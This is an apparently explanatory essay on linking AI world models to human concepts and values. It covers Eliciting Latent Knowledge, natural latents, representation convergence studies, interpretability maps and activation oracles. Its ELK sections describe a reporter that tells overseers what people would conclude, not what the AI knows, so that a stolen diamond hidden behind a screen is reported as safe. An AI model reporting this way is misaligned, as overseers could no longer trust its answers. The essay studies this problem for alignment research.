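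Their argument uses only facts about behaviour. An observer who could also see how Mary's brain reaches its decisions would have more evidence for an interpretation to fit. A planner that ignores all rewards would be a poor match for a brain that compares soups before ordering one. But the observer would then need a bridge from brain states to beliefs and desires. A later proposal for AI systems ran into the same difficulty.

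### The direct translator and the human simulator

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera in the vault will show if the AI carries out a given plan. The AI chooses a plan whose forecast looks good to people. But the forecast could look good because the plan lets a thief put a screen in front of the camera and take the diamond. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the screen in its internal states. The aim is to train another part, the reporter, to read those states and answer questions such as "is the diamond still in the vault?"

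People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would answer all of these correctly. The direct translator finds the states that represent the diamond and converts them into human terms. For instance, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator checks whether any point inside the vault contains the diamond. The human simulator uses only the forecast video and the plan to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. When the thief uses the screen, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. The simulator corresponds to the bridge "whatever the people who labelled the record would call diamond".

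A preference for short reporters could favour the human simulator over the direct translator when the predictor's model is very detailed. The simulator has to contain a complete model of how people think about the world, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. But Christiano and colleagues point out that those definitions could get longer without any obvious limit as the predictor's model becomes more detailed, for example as it moves from rigid bodies to molecules, then atoms, then fields. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulator takes 100,000 bits, and that the translator starts at 20,000 and doubles in length with each new layer. After three layers the translator takes 160,000 bits, so the rule selects the simulator.

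This has the same structure as Williams's argument about Pythagorean worlds, with the human simulator in place of the interpretation about numbers. Christiano and colleagues admit that the physical world can't supply new layers forever. They are more worried about models whose concepts don't match ours at any level. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* considers an extreme version, in which a faithful translation of human concepts would be too long to fit in the AI system at all.

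A system that translates between the two models may still do so in the wrong way. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* considers the possibility that the simplest method is to generate a video from the AI's model and then work out what state of the human model could have produced it. This is a version of the sensor bridge with a camera as the sensor, so the answers will be wrong whenever the video is misleading.

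Christiano and colleagues considered other ways to penalise the human simulator. One is to penalise the time a reporter takes, because the simulator has to infer an answer while the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor is big enough, looking things up may take longer than simulating a person. Another is to penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. The simulator needs only the video and the plan, so it works with almost any predictor, while a translator works with only one. However, a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking which predictor it was attached to and giving nonsensical answers for all but one.

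Later proposals met similar counterexamples. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict, because the simulator's answers depend on less information. But a simulator could use the predictor's internal states as a source of random numbers and choose among all the situations that fit the video. This would make its answers just as variable without making them more honest. The centre, which published the 2021 report, has since broadened its research. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists several tools for describing the algorithms inside a model, including an optional one for telling whether the model's outputs look good "for the right reasons". Such a tool would compare how a model reaches its answers, so the honest reporter would not have to be the shorter one.

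*Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* suggests a different way to count length. The complexity of honest answers could be offset if it helped to determine the model of how people think. Specifying which of a system's states correspond to "diamond" and "vault" already provides a lot of information about human concepts, and a model of human thought has to agree with that information. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the translator takes 160,000 bits but saves 90,000 of the bits needed to describe human thinking. It then adds only 70,000 bits overall, less than the simulator's 100,000. Under this suggestion, the rule would measure the length of everything the system has to learn, rather than the length of the bridge alone.

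### Labels, causes and assumptions

More labels can correct a wrong bridge, and two labelled imitations were enough to rule out the sensor, but labels can separate two bridges only if people can tell the difference in at least some cases. Christiano and colleagues considered giving people AI assistants to help them understand harder cases. People could then label more cases correctly, but the predictor might still contain information that neither they nor their assistants could work out with reasonable effort.

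Mistaken labels are worse than missing ones. As *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* notes, if people make predictable errors, a system that imitates them can fit the data better than one that answers honestly. With 1,024 cases, three fake diamonds that people labelled as real would add 30 bits to the description length of "six protons" and nothing to that of copying the labellers. If the error rate stays the same, collecting more labels widens the gap.

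A designer could respond by describing the errors separately, so that the complete account of the labels is "diamonds are made of atoms with six protons, and people are fooled by certain imitations". If the second part is short, this account is much shorter than one that lists each error. But it divides the labels into a truth and a flawed way of reporting it, just as Armstrong and Mindermann divided a policy into rewards and a flawed way of pursuing them. Their argument suggests that choosing an account by length alone will not reliably give the right division.

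Causal history might connect a word to its referent even when people and machines cannot recognise that referent. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) describe Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, although what he believes about "Peano" is true only of Gödel. He refers to Peano because his use of the name goes back through other speakers to Peano himself. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that the same may hold for a language model, because the history of the text it learned from connects that text to the world. They leave open whether such a model belongs to the community of speakers in the way this requires.

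If they are right, a model's word "diamond" may refer to diamonds rather than to sensor readings or human opinions, without any comparison of lengths. But this does not supply a bridge, because to protect real diamonds the agent needs its goal to depend on the right part of its world model, and a word's history does not ensure that. In an example of Putnam's that they discuss, a person's word "elm" refers to elms even if she can't tell an elm from a beech, because she defers to experts. An agent whose word "diamond" refers to diamonds might likewise be unable to identify any, and its behaviour might still depend on the sensor.

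Arbital suggests using causes more directly, by identifying diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. This requires a world model in which one can look up what causes what, and a way to choose among the many causes of each picture. The stone, the light it reflected, the camera and the photographer all help to cause a photograph of a diamond. The stone is the right choice, but "the state of the camera" may have a shorter description. Causal theories of reference faced the same difficulty in choosing between rabbits and their parts.

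Normative assumptions can rule out a bridge whatever its length. A designer might assume that people who ask for diamonds want the stones, not an instrument reading. This resembles Lewis's principle that people do not have a basic desire for a saucer of mud, which also had nothing to do with naturalness. The assumption is fairly easy to apply to the sensor, because the agent can still identify its own sensor readings when its model of physics changes. It is harder to apply to "whatever the labellers would say", since the agent has to find the labellers in its new model. Arbital raises the same problem for an agent that is supposed to ask its programmers when it is unsure. If its old model defined programmers as arrangements of carbon atoms, it needs a bridge to find them too.

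Length still matters under these constraints, because they allow many bridges. Labels and causal history do not exclude "six protons except in unobserved regions", and a list of assumptions about what people want would have to mention every such case. A preference for short bridges excludes all of them at once.

Bridge length would be most useful if the agent's model already had a category for diamonds. Arbital illustrates this hope with an invented example in which the best model of the world contains diamond as category number 803,844. The bridge would then only have to give that number, which takes 20 bits if there are about a million categories. That is shorter than the 25-bit sensor bridge, and deeper physics would not lengthen it. But any other category, including pictures of diamonds and convincing imitations, would also take 20 bits, so the choice among them would have to be based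 on the record. Two correctly labelled imitations could easily settle it if the choice were among a million categories rather than all possible definitions. Anything like this could work for what people value only if a model trained to predict the world had categories for those things.

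## Whether trained models share the same natural categories

If every good way of predicting the world involved a category for diamonds, any model that predicted well would have one, and the bridge would only need to point to it. This suggests a substitute for Lewis's metaphysics, in which a category could count as natural if different learners converge on it, whatever their designs and training data. Such a category would not need a definition in terms of particles, and researchers could look for it by comparing trained models.

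### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that another agent's concepts determine its own. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains these predictions with a latent variable (a quantity the agent uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly), and Alice's may be nothing like Bob's.

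Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. We can estimate the temperature precisely from any reasonably large region of the gas. Once we know it, the motions of the molecules in one region provide almost no information about those in a distant region.

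To see why a natural latent must translate, suppose that a dealer sells boxes of stones, and each box contains either only diamonds or only sapphires. X₁ and X₂ describe two stones from the same box. Alice's latent is the kind of stone in the box, which is natural if the stones are otherwise unrelated. Bob's latent is the number of the mine that supplied the box. Wentworth and Lorell require Bob's latent to satisfy mediation, so once he knows the mine, examining the first stone gives him no further information about the second. But the two stones are always of the same kind, so the mine number must already determine that kind. Alice's category is therefore a function of Bob's, although Bob never set out to represent it.

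The guarantee holds only for natural latents. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because once he knows X₁, learning X₁ adds nothing. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might choose, it must be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

The result is also robust to small errors. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The two batches nearly always agree unless the coin is almost fair. If every bias is equally likely at the start, seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's result. The theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

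These conditions depend on probabilities, not on the length of a definition, so they need no canonical language. Extra layers of matter below the quarks would not make temperature any less natural in this sense. But the conditions also depend on what the agents observe, which brings back Goodman's problem. Let X₁ and X₂ be two photographs of a stone, taken on the only day anyone examines it, and suppose that every stone is green or blue. If the photographs are undated, colour is a natural latent and grue is not, since a photograph does not show whether the day came before t. If the photographs are dated, the natural latent must include both the colour and the date. The pairs "green or blue, and the date" and "grue or bleen, and the date" then both qualify, because each can be calculated from the other. The theorem guarantees a translation between the two pairs but gives no reason to prefer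 either.

The theorem also relies on strong assumptions. Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂ and on how the parts are related, so the guarantee no longer applies when an AI notices a connection that people have missed. A natural latent may not exist, either. If the dealer had roughly sorted the boxes by size, the kind of stone would no longer explain everything the two stones have in common. Adding the typical size of stone in the box would fix that, but neither stone reveals this size exactly, so redundancy would fail. And if some boxes held imitations that matched diamonds in every observed respect, no stone would reveal the difference and Bob might have no variable for it, so the theorem does not protect an agent from valuing convincing fakes.

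### Pictures and captions

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks approach a shared statistical model of reality as they improve. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Two networks may give the same input completely different positions, so the researchers compared which inputs each network places close together. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks were more similar to one another.

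Researchers compared models trained only on text with vision models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten pictures that a vision model placed nearest to it and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption, then counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models agreed more with vision models. The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two matches in ten, though chance would give about one in a hundred.

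Huh and colleagues suggest several causes of convergence, one of which resembles reference magnetism. Many internal models could fit the same data, but neural networks tend to learn simple ones, so large networks may learn the same simple model. They also reproduced the finding that arranging colours by how often their names occur together in text, or by how often the colours themselves occur together in images, gives roughly the arrangement that human vision produces. This is some evidence that learners with different inputs would group green things together without any built-in preference for greenness.

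In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) questioned the earlier measurements because some similarity scores rise with a network's size even when two networks have nothing in common. Larger networks also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance. To correct for this in 204 pairs of models, they shuffled the captions so that each picture had the wrong one, recalculated the scores, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The correction lowered the correlation between a standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the overlap of neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which things are near each other, but not on the whole arrangement.

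Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with more candidates. The overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures and captions to 0.008 with 15 million. A picture of a car may have no close match in the small collection, so both models pick another vehicle. In the large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

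Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute at least part of this fall to the test itself, because the ten nearest of 15 million items are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024. This is a fair point about the size of the drop, but two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the harder test does separate models that share fine distinctions from models that do not. Longer captions did not close the gap. When Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words, agreement between pictures and text stopped improving at 100 to 250 words.

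Coarse agreement about neighbours is the best supported result, and it remains unclear whether models also converge on the larger arrangement. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, joined all the points in each model with the shortest network of lines and compared which pairs of points the lines connected. Better models agreed more on the connections, but much less on the exact distances. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared lines link a point to its nearest neighbour, so this measure largely repeats the neighbour test. They also showed that the correction for the number of layers can reverse a trend. In one family of language models, it changed a correlation with size from 0.68 to −0.85.

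### Translating without a dictionary

Comparisons between pictures and captions rely on people to pair them. A harder test is to match two models' representations without being given any pairs. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this with text embeddings, the lists of numbers some models use to represent a passage's meaning. They embedded a million passages with one model and a million different passages with another, then trained a translator called vec2vec on only the two sets of embeddings.

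The translator converts each embedding into a shared format and then into the other model's format. During training, other networks learn to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, which pushes the translator to produce realistic output. Realistic output could still have the wrong meaning, so the translator is also trained to recover the original embedding when it translates to the other model's format and back, and to keep passages close together if they were close before translation.

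The researchers then translated embeddings of new passages and checked whether each translation was closest to the correct match among 8,192 candidates. Across 20 combinations of models, the success rate was between 82% and 100%. Without translation, it was about zero for models built on different base networks. Training was unstable, so they ran it from several starting points and kept the best result. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations, which are much simpler maps, for the same task.

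This result bears on the permutation argument. Putnam could shuffle the referents of names because he changed the extensions of predicates to match. Here the distances between points stay fixed, so a shuffle can be detected unless it preserves them all. A large, irregular cloud of points may allow no shuffle that preserves every distance, just as a window at one end of de Blanc's corridor would let us tell east from west. Structure alone can therefore determine a translation between two models, provided they share that structure.

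How much trained models share depends on the models and the subject. On medical records, which differ greatly from the training passages, success ranged from 1% to 100%. For translation to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images, it ranged from 0% to 72%. The vec2vec results mostly concern text models trained for the same task, and Jha and colleagues limit their conjecture to models trained with the same objective on the same type of data.

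Translating between two models also does not connect either model to the world. Newman objected that a structure alone does not determine which things have it, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related objection to the Platonic hypothesis. Similar internal structures are not enough for shared content without a criterion for what the structures represent. For example, a state that responds to diamonds and to good imitations could represent diamonds, in which case its responses to imitations are errors, or it could represent "diamond or good imitation", in which case they are correct. Two models with this state would translate into each other perfectly on either reading. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the models are converging to.

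### Matching any algorithm to any network

Researchers who study the inside of a single network often want to show that it carries out a particular algorithm, and they face a version of the same problem. Given "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". It might do so by finding the name that appears only once. To test this, researchers choose a map that assigns the algorithm's intermediate result to a part of the network's internal activity. They copy that part from a run on one sentence into a run on another, and check whether the output changes as it should if the network uses the algorithm.

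*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, nearly any network passes this test for any algorithm that gives the same outputs. The proof assumes that different inputs produce different internal states, and that the internal states can lead to every possible output. Even an untrained network usually preserves enough information to identify its input. A complicated map can compute the algorithm's intermediate result from that information, so the network can pass the test without computing that result itself.

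They confirmed this on untrained language models with random weights. With a flexible enough map, the test for the Mary and John task gave a score of 100%. The method also matched the algorithm to small trained models that could not do the task.

The opposite kind of non-uniqueness also occurs. According to Sutter and colleagues, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) showed that several different algorithms can match the same network, so passing the test does not establish that the network uses one algorithm rather than another. Both results recall Putnam's model-theoretic argument, and in both cases the map needs a constraint besides fit.

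In practice, researchers usually require the map to be linear. A linear map can only take weighted sums of the numbers inside a network, so it can't carry out a complicated calculation of its own. This requirement rules out the maps in the proof, much as eligibility rules out shuffled interpretations. But Sutter and colleagues point out that the definition of a match does not require linearity, and that we have no principled way to weigh a map's simplicity against its accuracy. Lewis likewise gave no principled way to weigh eligibility against fit.

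One possible justification for allowing only linear maps is that networks actually store information linearly. The evidence is mixed. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), some researchers think linear maps allow too much and others think they allow too little. Small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols stored them in a clearly non-linear way. But as of 2025, nobody had found a large language model, trained on ordinary text, that represented one of an algorithm's variables non-linearly.

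A better reason to prefer linear maps is that each layer of a network typically begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's output, so it can easily use information that a linear map can extract from that output. This also answers an objection like Goodman's, that we could describe the internal states in distorted coordinates that make linear maps look complicated and complicated maps look linear. The network does not calculate in those coordinates, and its design supplies the vocabulary for judging which maps are simple, as physics did for Lewis. This does not show that every concept must have a linear map.

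Untrained networks can serve as a check. If a type of map finds the algorithm in an untrained network, finding it in a trained network with the same type of map is no evidence that the network learned it. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training went on. The simplicity of the map needed therefore seems to reflect something the network has learned, though no one has justified a particular cutoff for how simple a map must be. The check can reject maps that are too flexible, but several maps or algorithms may still pass it.

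### Turning a model's activity into text

A natural way to find a model's category for diamonds would be to ask what its internal activity means. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models to answer such questions. An activation oracle receives another model's internal activity and a question, such as what that model is thinking about, and answers in English. On tests of finding hidden properties of models, the oracles matched or outperformed the best earlier methods.

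Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report that oracles still make things up and give vague answers. They are also hard to evaluate, because an oracle may reconstruct the text the other model was reading and answer from that. Such an oracle resembles the human simulator, which answered from the video and ignored what the predictor knew. Several changes to training made the oracles more convenient to use but only slightly more capable.

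An oracle can also miss a concept that the model has. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that developed blind spots for particular concepts after further training, so an oracle's failure to report a concept does not show that the model lacks it. Oracles also do not normally indicate how confident they are. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to estimate confidence, using models with a secret word that never appeared in their output. If the investigator could list the possible words, scoring each one worked best. Otherwise, the best guide was how often twenty answers agreed. An investigator who does not know what concepts a model has cannot make such a list, and twenty answers could agree on the same mistake.

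Another approach does not need questions with known answers. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes the natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. One turns a model's internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to recover the activity from the description. Training reduces the difference between the original and the recovered activity. Researchers at Anthropic tried the method on three Claude models and found the descriptions readable and informative. But the descriptions also contained false claims about the text the model had been reading, and more training did not make these claims less frequent.

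The permutation argument suggests caution about this training method. If the describing model swapped the words "diamond" and "glass" everywhere, and the other model swapped them back, the recovered activity would be just as accurate. Accurate recovery therefore cannot ensure that the words have their ordinary meanings. In practice both models start out knowing English, which makes a complete swap unlikely, but a false detail can survive if it does not make recovery worse. As of late 2026, these tools can suggest what a model represents, and investigators can follow up by other means, but the tools are not yet accurate enough to serve as the bridge for an agent's values.

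### Categories for what people value

None of these experiments measured convergence on values. They used pictures from Wikipedia, photographs of everyday objects, and passages, tweets and emails on various topics. Huh and colleagues say that the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is easy to write but hard to convey in a picture, and they concede that abstract concepts will need a more careful version of their hypothesis.

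Having a category for something is also different from wanting it. Two agents could have the same category for diamonds while one makes them and the other destroys them. On Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed interpretation, Mary's preferences have the opposite sign but involve the same soups and restaurants. Convergence on shared categories could at best provide the terms for stating a goal.

For values, those terms would have to match human ones in borderline cases. A model and a human could agree that a typical adult is a person but disagree about whether chimpanzees are people, and agreement in the experiments was weakest on fine distinctions. A small mismatch that is harmless when a model sorts pictures of cars could matter a great deal if an agent used the category to decide whom to protect.

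Moral words raise a further problem, because the category that helps a learner predict people may not be the one they are trying to talk about. Suppose a model has to predict what the people of Utilitas call wrong. Let X₁ be one resident's verdicts on a thousand cases, and X₂ another resident's verdicts on a thousand others. The model can infer the local standard from either list. Once it knows the standard, one resident's verdicts barely help it predict the other's, provided their mistakes are unrelated. The local standard is therefore an approximate natural latent, and the same reasoning gives a different one in Kantopia.

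Every good predictor might converge on accurate categories for what each community calls wrong. But if the communities are really disagreeing about the same thing, at least one of them is mistaken. An agent that used either category as its goal would be following the bridge "whatever the people who labelled the record would call wrong", including the labellers' moral mistakes.
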